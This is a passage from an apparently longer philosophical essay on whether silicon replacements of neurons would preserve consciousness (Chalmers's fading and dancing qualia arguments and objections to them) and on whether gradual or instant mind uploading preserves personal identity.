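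Bram van Heuveln, Eric Dietrich and Michiharu Oshima argue in *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) that the argument fails and that nobody can repair it. An opponent could point out, for instance, that you notice a change by comparing what you see with your memory of a moment ago. If the silicon circuit makes red things look blue, it may also affect what it is like to remember them. The man would compare an apple that looks blue with a memory that now seems blue, and find no difference. He would still be mistaken, but about the past instead of something in front of him, which is easier to accept. This doesn't make Joe's mistake easier to accept, because he is wrong about the headache he has now.

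Together, the two arguments support Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have exactly the same kinds of experience. A system's functional organisation consists of how many parts it has, what states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. A fine-grained description of this organisation has enough detail to determine how the system would behave in any situation. For a brain, Chalmers thinks a description of its neurons is probably enough.

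Chalmers claims only that this holds in our world as a law of nature. The argument doesn't explain why brains are conscious. In his reply to commentators, he says it puts neurons and chips on a par, so that if one system is conscious, so is its isomorph. People who find it mysterious that a brain has experiences should find it equally mysterious that a computer does.

### Searle's patient and Block's nation

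The philosopher John Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their biology, and that simulating a brain would not produce experiences, just as simulating a stomach would not digest a meal. Chalmers replies that we have no idea how neurons produce consciousness either, and that nobody has identified a difference between neurons and silicon that would explain why only neurons can.

Searle also proposed a different ending to the replacement story. As the chips take over, the patient realises that he is going blind. A doctor holds up a red object and asks what he sees. He wants to shout that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Unlike Joe, who is wrong about his own experience, this patient knows he is blind but has lost control of what he says.

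Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to his horrified thought "I'm going blind." His remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if he could see, and Searle doesn't think the chips have thoughts of their own. Only someone who believes the mind is largely independent of the brain could accept a thought with no matching brain activity, and Searle doesn't believe that. A biological theorist therefore does better to say that Joe is mistaken than that he is trapped.

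Ned Block's best-known objection is that organisation is too easy to copy. If the people of China each took the part of a neuron and signalled to one another in the pattern of a brain, it seems absurd that the nation as a whole would have a headache. Chalmers replies that it seems just as absurd that a mass of neurons should have one, and yet it does. He extends the replacement story to this case by imagining surgeons who replace neurons with tiny people instead of chips. Fewer and fewer of these people could then do the work, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one clerk did everything with marks on paper. Chalmers accepts that there would still be experiences, though they wouldn't be the clerk's.

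If the clerk took one second to update each neuron, he would need about 2,700 years to update them all once. If each second of brain activity required a thousand such rounds, a one-second throb of the headache would take him 2.7 million years. Many people will be more certain that the clerk's files contain no headache than that nobody could be as wrong as Joe. Chalmers can fairly say that intuitions about strange systems are unreliable, but his argument also relies on an intuition about a person unlike anyone who has ever lived.

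### Could a healthy mind be so wrong?

Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. For example, some patients who go blind after brain damage insist they can still see. Chalmers replies that the damage has also impaired these patients' reasoning, whereas Joe is as sensible as anyone else. Healthy people make smaller mistakes. Most of us think we see colour and detail across the whole scene in front of us until someone tests the edges of our vision. But we can discover such mistakes, and they are mostly about things we aren't attending to, while Joe is attending to his headache and no test would reveal his mistake.

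The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed that people test brain chips on themselves. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) explains how this would work. Doctors temporarily suppress a small region of your brain and let a chip do its job. You then check whether anything is missing from your experience. If you notice a loss, the doctors stop. Otherwise they leave the chip in and go on to the next region. One bad result might only reflect a badly designed chip, but if you reached the end without noticing any loss, Schneider would take that as good evidence that silicon can support consciousness.

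Schneider wouldn't trust the word of someone whose whole brain had been replaced at once, since such a person might claim to be conscious without feeling anything. She would trust someone who had just received one small chip. Udell and Schwitzgebel object that anyone who distrusts the fully replaced person should also distrust people partway through the replacement, especially near the end. Anyone who trusts all of them doesn't need her test. Suppose one region of your brain produces the feeling of thirst, and another queries it when you ask yourself whether you are thirsty. If a chip takes over the first region's job, it will answer the query just as the tissue would have, so you will conclude that you still feel thirsty whether or not you do.

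Chalmers says much the same about his own switch. He sees no point in trying the experiment because we already know that the subject will report no change, though he thinks the report would be hard to dispute. But if the subject would say the same thing whichever theory was true, the report can't be evidence for either. The chip test avoids this problem only because Schneider expects silicon chips to differ from neurons at the smallest scale, so that people might notice something. It could therefore find faulty chips, as Moravec's button could, and Udell and Schwitzgebel think it might help check that a replacement has kept the right internal structure.

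The thirst example also suggests a strong reply to the fading-qualia argument. Chalmers finds Joe's errors incredible because nothing in Joe's brain is malfunctioning. But a working fuel gauge will read "full" on an empty tank if someone replaces the sensor with a device that sends the signal for a full tank. If experience depends on biology, the chips in Joe's head are such devices. A biological theorist can add that in the rest of us the experience exists and helps cause what we say about it, so our reports of it aren't right merely by luck.

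A defender of Chalmers could reply that a fuel tank can be empty whatever its gauge reads, but a headache seems to be nothing more than how a person's head feels to him. Joe feels a slight twinge, gives it his full attention, and sincerely believes that his head is throbbing. If the slightness of the pain makes no difference to anything he thinks, wants or does, it is hard to say in what sense the pain is slight. This is a serious problem for biological theories, but it doesn't refute them, because everything we know about how well people judge their own experience comes from people without chips.

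### A fourth possibility

Consciousness might stop without vanishing suddenly or fading. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it works as a whole. Replacing neurons might then make it less and less clear that Joe was conscious, without first making any of his experiences fainter. No single neuron would make the difference, just as losing one hair never makes someone bald. At no stage would Joe definitely be conscious and also wrong about what he was experiencing.

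Chalmers had already answered the objection that his argument is like the fallacy that, because removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, a single grain must be a heap. He accepts that there may be a continuum between conscious and unconscious systems, and rejects the intermediate cases only because people in them would be so wrong about themselves. That answer doesn't work against Mogensen, whose intermediate cases involve no such error.

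The weak point in Mogensen's proposal is the idea that consciousness can be vague. A very faint experience is still an experience, and it is hard to imagine a state in which there is neither definitely something it is like to be Joe nor definitely nothing. Chalmers makes a related objection to Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the quantity of someone's consciousness could shrink while its quality stayed the same. He says the amount of information in the person's experience must still either decline gradually or drop to zero at once. But someone who thinks consciousness can be vague will say this amount can be vague too. The fading-qualia argument is therefore only as strong as the case that there is always a definite answer to whether someone is conscious.

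### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, conflicts with Chalmers's principle on whether ordinary computers can be conscious. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it has a property called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how far the present state of the whole system constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts would do separately. The parts must be physical, such as neurons or transistors, and must affect one another in both directions. A system in which signals only travel forwards has a Φ of zero, however intelligently it behaves.

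A conventional computer simulates a brain by working through the equations for its neurons a few at a time. The simulated neurons influence one another in the program, but the transistors running it have nothing like the brain's dense two-way connections. The theory therefore implies that the computer has almost no consciousness, even if the simulation is perfect. It also implies that a brain built from separate chips, each physically connected to thousands of others as a neuron is, could be about as conscious as the original, because it could have about as much Φ. Someone who believed the theory would accept nanotransfer if the replacement parts stayed in the head and were wired like neurons, but refuse it if those parts sent the processing to an ordinary computer by radio. Chalmers sees no important difference between the two cases, because he thinks the simulated neurons have the right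 organisation wherever they run.

If technicians moved Joe's neurons to an ordinary computer one at a time, his Φ would fall while he went on praising the uniforms. The theory therefore implies that he would become badly wrong about his experience. Its supporters can accept this, since they already hold that intelligence and consciousness can each exist without the other. They can also accept that consciousness might be lost suddenly. Under the theory, where several systems overlap, only the one with the most Φ is conscious, so a small change in wiring could abruptly change which system that is. But these consequences are only as credible as the theory, which is very controversial. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, which others in the field thought unfair.

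### Could anyone make a perfect replacement?

The discussion so far assumes that the chips do exactly what neurons do. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield doubts that uploading could meet this standard, because neurons adapt to new situations and a simulation would need all the chemistry that lets them adapt. Chalmers agrees that it would need the chemistry, but says this means simulating more detail, not something different in kind. He thinks it could take centuries.

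His answer seems right in principle, but Greenfield's point shows that nanotransfer is harder than it first appears. A device that monitors a neuron for an hour can record how it responds in that time, but not how it would change after a month of piano lessons or a bereavement. The designers would have to know in advance the rules by which neurons change, and neuroscientists are far from knowing them. With gradual replacement, doctors could at least replace a small region, wait a year, and see whether the person still learned normally before going further.

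The replacement parts may not need to be perfect. One commentator thought that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replied that an upload only has to match the original to within the brain's ordinary background noise. Neurons don't respond identically every time, so a chip would be good enough if its responses differed from a neuron's by no more than the neuron's own responses vary.

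The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises a deeper doubt in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he argues that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* reports that some neurons interact directly with metabolism, the chemistry by which cells keep themselves alive, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. A simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, so if consciousness depends on real metabolism, a simulation would not be enough.

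According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth is open to consciousness in AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to build them into an artificial neuron, though the neuron might have to be very different from a silicon chip.

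Schwitzgebel separates two easily confused claims in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*. The first is that computers will never do everything a brain does, because some abilities depend on fine-grained biology such as metabolism. He thinks the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds a view of this kind. The second is that a machine could do everything a conscious being does, at least in broad outline, and still lack the biology that consciousness requires. This is one way to read Searle. Schwitzgebel thinks Block explores both claims.

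Chalmers's argument applies only to the claim that a perfect substitute would lack consciousness. If no chip can do a neuron's job, Joe could not exist, and there is nothing to explain about what he would feel. Chalmers makes the same point about the possibility that no computation can reproduce what neurons do, though he sees little evidence for it. Mogensen likewise notes that the principle of organisational invariance could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only brain cells to have the right organisation.

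For someone deciding whether to upload, that would make the principle useless. They need to know about the parts engineers can actually make, which may fall short in ways that affect consciousness. If a fault also changed how the person thought or behaved, somebody would probably notice, and the doctors could stop the replacement. A fault that affected only consciousness would be undetectable, and the fading-qualia argument is the main reason to think there are no such faults.

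Chalmers predicts that most people will stop worrying about whether consciousness lasts once they know others with partly artificial brains, because these friends and relatives will behave as they always have and it will seem prejudiced to think they have become zombies. He is probably right about what people will believe. But chips that reproduced behaviour perfectly would convince everyone even if they produced no experiences, so people's belief that consciousness had lasted would not be evidence that it had. And people who were sure that it had lasted could still ask whether the conscious person with the artificial brain was Dave.

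## Replacing one per cent of a brain each month, and whether the person lasts

Chalmers argues that the conscious person with the artificial brain would be Dave, provided that surgeons get there in small steps. In his example, they replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. A month later they replace another 1%, and they carry on until, after 100 months, no tissue is left. He assumes that Dave stays conscious throughout, as the fading-qualia argument suggests. He calls the man after *n* months Daveₙ. If Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation, the argument is:

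1. For every *n* below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

"Identical" here means numerically identical, so the conclusion is that the same man started with a living brain and ended with a silicon one. The middle line follows because identity is transitive.

The surgeons would have to replace 860 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons each month, or about 330 a second if they worked day and night for the whole eight years and four months. Natural losses are much slower. One well-known estimate, based on counts in the brains of Danes who had died at different ages, is that an adult loses about 85,000 neurons a day from the cortex, or roughly one a second.

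### Could one neuron make the difference?

A pessimist who accepts the logic might deny that Dave survives every month's replacements. Suppose they think he dies in month 60. We can divide that month's replacements ever more finely, as in the fading-qualia argument, until his death depends on a single neuron. On this view, Dave is alive just before a robot replaces that neuron, and just afterwards a different man is finishing Dave's sentence, with some 35 billion of Dave's neurons still working in his head.

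Chalmers finds it hard to accept that replacing one neuron could kill Dave. He adds that if it could, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing us without our knowing it. We would have more reason to worry than Dave, because nothing takes over the work of a neuron that dies naturally.

People who hold the brain version of the biological theory can at least explain why there should be a limit. They think a person survives only if enough of the same living brain remains. Half seems to be enough, though a very small piece presumably isn't. They don't have to think that "enough" means an exact number of neurons. They can say that asking which neuron's replacement ended Dave's life is like asking which grain's removal stopped a heap of sand from being a heap.

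### Heaps, paintings and Napoleon

The same kind of reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, so the form of the 100-month argument isn't enough to show that Dave survives.

Reasoning of this form can also lead to a true conclusion. A girl of five is the same person one second later, and the second after that. About 1.4 billion seconds later she is a woman of fifty, and most people would say she is still the same person. We can tell that the heap argument goes wrong because we already know that one grain is not a heap. We don't know whether Dave₁₀₀ is Dave, so the comparison with heaps doesn't tell us whether the argument about Dave goes wrong too.

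A thing survives a series of small changes unless they add up to a change that things of its kind cannot survive. Parfit describes an artist who paints a self-portrait and then repaints it until it shows his father. No single brushstroke makes much difference, but by the end the self-portrait no longer exists. A caterpillar changes much more as it becomes a butterfly, yet it remains the same animal.

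Parfit uses a series of cases called the Psychological Spectrum, adapted from an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams, to test what would end a person's existence. A surgeon can flip many switches that alter someone's brain. The first few would remove some of the person's memories, add some apparent memories of Napoleon's life, make the person more bad-tempered, and stop them from being upset when they see people killed. If the surgeon flipped all the switches, the resulting person would be just like Napoleon and have nothing left of the original mind. It is hard to believe that the original person would survive a certain number of switches but not one more. Yet if no single switch can make the difference, the person survives them all.

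People who think survival depends on psychological continuity can't accept that result, so they can't defend the 100-month argument merely by saying that a small change never makes the difference between life and death. A better defence is that each of the surgeon's switches removes some of my memories and character, and these losses add up, whereas Dave's circuits remove none. On a biological theory, however, Dave's losses add up too, because he has a little less living tissue each month. The argument therefore can't settle which theory is right, because their supporters disagree about which losses are fatal.

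Parfit also imagines scientists replacing my cells with exact duplicates, in cases that range from 1% of them to all of them. In another series, the new cells increasingly match those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. In the last case, the resulting person is exactly like her and has none of my cells or memories. Nobody could plausibly say that I would be that person. So either there is a sharp line that no one could ever find, or in some of the cases there is no answer to whether the resulting person is me. Parfit finds the second much easier to believe.

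In 1979, Peter Unger imagined removing a person's cells one at a time. If no single removal ends the person's existence, the person must still exist when no cells are left. Because this is absurd, Unger concluded that the person had never existed. He later changed his mind, but his argument shows that assuming tiny changes never matter can lead to extreme conclusions.

### Surviving to a degree

A pessimist could say that Dave's survival is sometimes indeterminate. Around month 70, perhaps, it is neither true nor false that the man in the hospital is Dave. On Parfit's view, Dave's question "Will he be me?" would then be empty, as it is when surgeons divide a man's brain. We can settle such cases for heaps by deciding, for instance, that ten grains make a heap and nine don't. But Dave would take little comfort if the hospital settled his case the same way.

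The pessimist could instead drop identity and say that survival comes in degrees. Suppose we measure the degree by the fraction of parts two of the men share. Each month's man has 99% of the parts of the man before him, so he continues that man almost completely. But Dave shares only half his parts with Dave₅₀ and none with Dave₁₀₀. On this view the surgeons kill Dave slowly, although no single operation does him much harm.

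Many people feel sure that they will either survive a procedure or not, with nothing in between. Weber thinks this is because we usually imagine our own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine a borderline case of having an experience. He argues that this doesn't rule out indeterminate survival. But he also thinks a person might survive fully as long as there was enough continuity, with borderline cases only below that level. If so, Dave could survive slow replacement completely even if some other procedures were borderline.

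Chalmers finds it counterintuitive that survival could be indeterminate or a matter of degree. He also sees no clear reason to say that Dave dies gradually rather than that he lives throughout. This seems a fair reply to the comparison with heaps, which shows only that the argument might fail, so the pessimist needs a separate reason to think that it does.

### Does the ordinary turnover of matter kill us too?

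Chalmers also argues that if gradual replacement is killing Dave, the everyday replacement of matter in our brains may be gradually killing us. The strength of this reply depends on what our brains replace. Parfit notes that our bodies replace their cells several times in a life, except for some brain cells. Swedish researchers dated brain cells using carbon-14 from nuclear tests and found that neurons in the adult cortex are about as old as the person. But a neuron breaks down and replaces most of its proteins within days or weeks, so much of the matter in your cortex is new even though the cells are old.

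Dave's procedure differs from the turnover everyone undergoes in more than speed. In ordinary turnover, a living cell makes its own new parts, of the same kind as the old ones, and stays alive throughout. Dave's surgeons discard the cell and install something that isn't alive. A biological theorist can say that ordinary turnover doesn't kill anyone because it is part of being alive. Chalmers's reply works against the view that Dave dies because he loses his original matter, but not against the view that he dies because he loses his living tissue.

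If the surgeons spent the 100 months replacing Dave's neurons with living ones, grown in a laboratory and connected exactly like the old ones, few people would say that he had died, even though none of his original neurons would remain. If he would survive this, gradual replacement isn't fatal in itself. A pessimist would then have to say that silicon is the problem, and explain why living tissue matters to survival even if it doesn't matter to consciousness.

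The view that we are organisms gives only limited support to pessimism here. Weber points out that on the standard version of that view, the brain is not essential to the organism's survival. Replacing only the brain therefore need not end the organism's life. Dave₁₀₀ has a silicon brain, but his body still breathes, digests food and heals, so he may well be the same organism. On this view, the danger would come if he later left his body behind, as Moravec's patient does when the surgeon connects the computer to a new body.

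The brain version of the biological theory is harder to answer. Weber argues that a new part becomes an old part once it has worked with the rest for a while. If the surgeons go slowly enough, each state of Dave's brain comes mostly from old parts, which provides the immanent causation that a thing needs to last. The same brain then exists throughout, slowly turning from tissue into silicon. Weber thinks whether to keep calling it a brain is only a question about words. A pessimist can reply that a brain is a living organ by definition, so Dave no longer has one. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that Dave no longer exists, and it would be strange if he had died in the middle of a thought that carried on without interruption.

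### An unbroken stream of consciousness

Chalmers makes this kind of continuity the basis of a second argument. He supposes that Dave is conscious the whole time and that the replacement takes hours instead of years, with one neuron replaced at a time. He then argues:

1. Dave's consciousness is continuous from moment to moment, because replacing a neuron or a small group of neurons doesn't disrupt it.
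2. If it is continuous from moment to moment, it is continuous throughout.
3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness.
4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person survives throughout.

He says someone could deny one of these claims but would find it uncomfortable. He thinks continuity of consciousness is an extremely strong reason to say that a person continues, especially when memory and character continue too.

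The second claim is safer than the heap argument, though the two may look similar, because a stream with no gap at any point is unbroken however long it lasts. The last claim, that a single stream always belongs to a single person, is the most doubtful.

Williams's original case gives this claim some support. As Parfit describes it, a surgeon removes my memories and gives me Napoleon's while I am conscious and in pain. It is hard to believe that the pain stops being mine halfway through. But if I feel all of it, I survive without my memories or character, which psychological theorists say is impossible. Dave keeps his memories and character as well as his stream of consciousness, so his case doesn't force anyone to choose between them.

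One could also doubt whether a stream of consciousness has the same owner throughout. Parfit discusses, and rejects, the view that each of us is a separate mental thing that might suddenly cease to exist. On this view, a new one could take over your body and memories while you read this page, and no one would notice. If that could happen to Dave, it could happen to anyone, and nothing suggests that replacing his brain with silicon would make it more likely.

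In his 2012 reply, Chalmers agrees that a change of owner is not obviously inconceivable. He also notes that it is tricky to describe a continuous stream without assuming that it has a single owner. If "a single stream" means one that belongs to one person, the argument is circular. He therefore suggests a neutral term, q-continuity, for experiences that flow into one another regardless of who has them. The argument is not circular if "a single stream" means a q-continuous one, but someone could then consistently accept that Dave's stream was continuous and deny that Dave survived.

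The philosopher Barry Dainton, who wrote a commentary on Chalmers's paper, bases identity on continuity of consciousness. Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the commentaries, reports that Dainton thinks this approach can solve some of the problems with Parfit's.

Dreamless sleep is an obvious difficulty for Dainton. Dave would go to bed about 3,000 times in 100 months, and if survival required an unbroken stream of consciousness, he might be a new person every morning, with or without surgery. Dainton's solution, as Chalmers describes it, is that survival depends on the potential for a continuous stream. The person who wakes up is the one who fell asleep if a single stream would have connected them had the brain been conscious all night.

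Dave keeps this potential throughout gradual uploading, so on Dainton's theory he survives, even if he sleeps through some of the operations. If technicians destroy his brain and start a computer model later, he loses this potential and dies. Dainton is therefore a selective optimist: he thinks people can survive gradual uploading but not all-at-once uploading.

Chalmers's main doubt is that if Dave had stayed awake, that itself might have affected who was there in the morning. Perhaps the same person would have lasted through a night awake, but a different person wakes after a night's sleep. Chalmers admits that he may be wrong and that Dainton has thought about this more than he has. Even if Chalmers is right, the doubt applies to everyone who sleeps, so it gives Dave no special reason to refuse the surgery.

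### Jumps and duplicates

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who proposed the chip test, doubt that anyone could survive any kind of uploading. One of their objections is that objects don't disappear from one place and appear in another without passing through the places in between. According to Chalmers, they think gradual uploading involves such a jump too, at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the upload comes into existence.

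Chalmers replies that no such moment occurs in gradual uploading as he understands it. Dave has a complete working brain at every stage, with 1% of it silicon after a month, 2% after two months and so on. If he changes location at all, he does so one neuron at a time. Chalmers also denies that every jump is fatal. A university can survive being moved to another town by decree, without occupying the places in between, and a database can survive a move from one computer to another.

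The university is not a very good comparison, because people can decide where a university is but not where Dave is. But Chalmers doesn't need it to defend gradual uploading. His reply works best if the circuits stay inside Dave's head. If the robots send the processing by radio to a data centre in Iceland, half of Dave's thinking might happen there and half in his skull. This would be strange, but it wouldn't involve a jump, just as a company can move abroad gradually by opening an office in another country and later closing the original one.

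Corabi and Schneider's other objection is that if gradual uploading preserves continuity of consciousness, it should be possible to duplicate that continuity in several places. One person could then be gradually uploaded to two computers, though he can't be identical to two people. Chalmers replies that this is less easy than it sounds, because the new parts have to work with what remains of the old brain. He considers three ways of adding a second set of parts:

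- The second set only copies what the first set does and has no effect on the brain. It is then a backup and not part of Dave.
- Both sets affect the brain together. They are then most naturally one system with duplicate parts.
- Both sets work with the brain at first but end up as two independent systems, each with some continuity of consciousness with the original.

He treats the last case as fission, much as if surgeons had slowly divided the brain of a conscious Dave. He thinks the most natural view is that Dave survives in a way that falls short of identity but still gives Dave much of what he cares about. If so, gradual uploading raises no new problem beyond those of the divided brain.

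This seems right, but the stream-of-consciousness argument then needs a qualification. If one stream can split into two, an unbroken stream doesn't guarantee identity, because both branches are continuous with the original. The argument can show that Dave₁₀₀ is Dave only if nobody has made a second Dave along the way. This won't trouble someone who agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters, but someone who wants to be the person who exists at the end has a reason to make sure the surgeons don't create a second one. Corabi and Schneider have since responded to Chalmers's objections and still think we have good reason to be pessimistic about both gradual and instant uploading.

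### What would it prove if people accepted it?

Chalmers expects most people to accept that gradual uploading is survival, just as he expects them to accept that consciousness lasts. Some groups may keep believing the process kills people, but he thinks this belief will come to seem "faintly ridiculous".

Here too, people's belief that they had survived would be poor evidence that they had. Dave₁₀₀ would say he was Dave whether or not he was. The teletransporter's Replica would also claim to be the original person, and so would an upload made while the original was still alive. An essay by Carboncopies describes how, after nondestructive uploading, the upload would feel sure that the procedure had worked, while the original would be equally sure that it had failed. Anyone who trusted Dave₁₀₀ but not the upload would be relying on what they already believed about the two procedures.

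Some people give more weight to what an upload would say. Keith Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, resists any theory that contradicts an upload's own first-person point of view. It does seem arrogant to tell someone who remembers your childhood games that he never played them. But BioDave and DigiDave would both say they are Dave, and they can't both be numerically identical to him. Such testimony may support the view that a person can survive as two people, but it can't show that Dave₁₀₀ is numerically identical to the man who signed the consent form.

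A sudden replacement might also be harder for families to accept, even if it were no more dangerous. With gradual uploading, there is no day when it would make sense to hold a funeral, so people would be less likely to think that Dave had died, even if he had.

### How confident is Chalmers?

Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. He is more confident that it is the safest kind of uploading, and at one point calls it "certainly" the safest. He says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were life in an increasingly slow biological body.

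The claim that gradual uploading is safer than instant uploading is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on one theory of identity. If psychological continuity is enough for survival, Dave survives either way. If he also needs a continuous stream of consciousness, or a lasting object to support it, gradual uploading may preserve these while instant uploading does not. It is hard to find a plausible theory on which he would survive instant uploading but not gradual uploading.

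"Safest" here only compares one kind of uploading with another on whether the person survives if everything works. Eight years of brain surgery could easily be more medically dangerous than a single scan. On the brain version of the biological theory, Dave might die whether he is uploaded gradually or in a single scan.

Chalmers also says, more cautiously, that insofar as we ordinarily survive over many years, we could survive gradual uploading too. This allows that ordinary survival may be less than we think it is, a possibility he takes up in his reply to commentators.

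### Deep survival and the alternative

In that reply, Chalmers contrasts two views of survival. On the first, there are deep facts about survival, as believers in a further fact hold. He calls this Edenic survival, by analogy with colour. An apple's redness looks like a simple quality spread over its surface. Apples may have been like that in the Garden of Eden, but he thinks they probably aren't in our world. Likewise, it seems to most of us that the same self simply carries on from day to day, and that may or may not be true.

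If there is Edenic survival, continuity of consciousness could be a sign of it without being the same thing. Chalmers suggested in his original paper that once we know there is a continuous stream of consciousness, no question remains about whether the person survives, but in 2012 he says this is not so clear. Continuity might be the best guide we have and still sometimes mislead us. A law of nature might connect continuity with Edenic survival, but philosophers and scientists could have great difficulty discovering it. He adds that if continuity is enough for survival, gradual uploading will do at least as well as destructive uploading, and quite possibly better. He can also conceive of someone surviving destructive uploading, though he is far from sure that this is possible in our world.

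The other view, which Chalmers calls deflationary, holds that a person today is related to later people by their body, their memories, the causes of their thoughts and so on, and that no deeper fact settles whether the person survives. Chalmers is somewhat more sympathetic to this view. He divides it into a moderate version, which he attributes to Parfit, and an extreme one. On the moderate version, these relations give us some reason to care about the later people. On the extreme version, we just do care about some later people, and the relations give us no special reason to care about one more than another, at least not in the way that we care about ourselves.

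Chalmers thinks the extreme version is more consistent, though also more counterintuitive. We ordinarily care about continuity because we take it as a sign that we will still exist in the Edenic sense. If nobody ever exists in that sense, he doesn't see what reason we have left to care about continuity.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *She won't be me*, accepts that we never survive even from one moment to the next, and finds the idea "rather liberating and thrilling". She says the self that seems so important now will soon be gone, but its words and actions will make many future selves happier or unhappier. Chalmers agrees that we can care about future selves for other reasons, such as wanting them to finish our projects. But he cannot give up the more selfish kind of concern, and expects it to keep influencing our lives, like other desires that have no rational basis.

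He concludes from this that uploading will be as good as ordinary survival if people grow to feel roughly the same concern for their uploads as they now feel for themselves in later life. His prediction about friends and relatives matters more on this view. If there are deep facts, everyone could accept gradual uploading and be wrong, but without them there is nothing to be wrong about, and whether uploading is as good as living on depends on what people care about.

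Chalmers avoids Weir's dilemma because he doesn't treat identity as both deep and not deep. But his conclusion is no more reassuring than Parfit's claim about the Replica, since it too implies that ordinary survival is less than we thought. Someone who is afraid of dying on the operating table may not be comforted to hear that they don't survive an ordinary night in the deep sense either.

The conclusion also depends on people caring about their uploads as they care about themselves, so it gives anyone who doesn't no reason to start. Gradual uploading would also lose its special advantage. If people came to care just as much about an upload made overnight from a scan, overnight uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival too, and a hundred months of surgery would be worthwhile only for those who still cared whether the process was gradual.

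## Speeding up the replacement until it is instant

To examine how gradual uploading has to be, Chalmers imagines the surgeons working faster and faster. He starts from the claim that Dave survives when they replace his brain over several years. He finds it hard to see why the outcome should differ in principle if they replaced it in a few hours, still one neuron at a time. He then shortens the hours to minutes, which seems to him to raise no new issue, and the minutes to seconds.

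He is less sure about seconds. At that speed the surgeons would replace large pieces of the brain from one moment to the next, so it is less certain that Dave's consciousness would be continuous. But if Dave survives an upload that takes minutes, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes seconds. The limit of the series is instant uploading, in which the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. If DigiDave is the instant upload, the argument is:

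1. Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading, he survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.

Both procedures destroy the original brain, so this is an argument that people can survive destructive uploading. It conflicts with the argument about BioDave and DigiDave, which concluded that DigiDave is not Dave even when the technicians destroy the brain. Chalmers says the two arguments can't both be sound. Both could be sound if survival required less than identity, as Parfit thinks, because Dave might then have what matters in survival even though DigiDave was somebody else. People who want to be the upload in the strict sense have to reject one of the arguments. If they already accept gradual uploading, they can reject this one by denying its second premise.

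### Is an instant different from a second?

The limit of a series can lack a property that every member has. The numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all greater than zero, but their limit is zero. Similarly, every upload that takes time passes through stages in which Dave's brain is part tissue and part silicon, but an instant upload has no such stages. Chalmers allows that the limit may differ from everything before it, though he calls this "at least unobvious". He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate brains play a vital role in passing Dave's identity from the old brain to the new one.

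Rough arithmetic makes this reply more plausible. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, and it takes a few thousandths for one neuron to make another fire. If the surgeons replaced all 86 billion neurons in one second, they would replace 86 million, or 0.1% of the brain, in each thousandth of a second, so most of the new neurons would have time to exchange signals with old ones. If the surgeons took only a ten-thousandth of a second, the brain would still pass through every mixture of tissue and silicon, but the mixed brains would do nothing, because every living neuron would be replaced before it could respond to an artificial one. A pessimist can say that replacement becomes a different kind of event at about this speed.

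That is a reason to treat gradual and instant uploading differently, but it would count an upload that took one second as gradual. People who prefer gradual uploading usually imagine that it takes years, or at least days, and few of them would be happy with one second. To rule that out, they need to say that the intermediate brains have to do something slower than exchanging signals.

Perhaps the intermediate stages have to support experiences. By most estimates it takes a few tenths of a second to become aware of something, so in a one-second upload the surgeons would replace a tenth or more of Dave's brain during a single experience. Chalmers limited his dancing-qualia argument to fairly small circuits for a similar reason. But if the new neurons do exactly what the old ones did, Dave's next thought will follow from his last one however fast the replacement is, and he won't notice an interruption.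 Anyone who thinks his stream of consciousness has broken would have to explain what the break is.

### The ship of Theseus

Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Parfit describes a wooden ship that people repair in harbour for fifty years, until none of the original wood is left. He says it is the same ship because it has been physically continuous all along.

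He explains physical continuity with the example of a billiard ball. If the ball on the table today is the one he played with last year, a line runs through space and time from where that ball was to where this one is. There was a ball at every point on the line, and it was there partly because there was a ball at the point just before.

Chalmers finds it plausible that the ship would survive even if carpenters replaced all its planks within days or minutes. If they built a duplicate from scratch, with no intermediate stages, the result would arguably be a new ship. The pessimist about instant uploading seems to need an example like this, of a familiar object that survives fast replacement but not copying.

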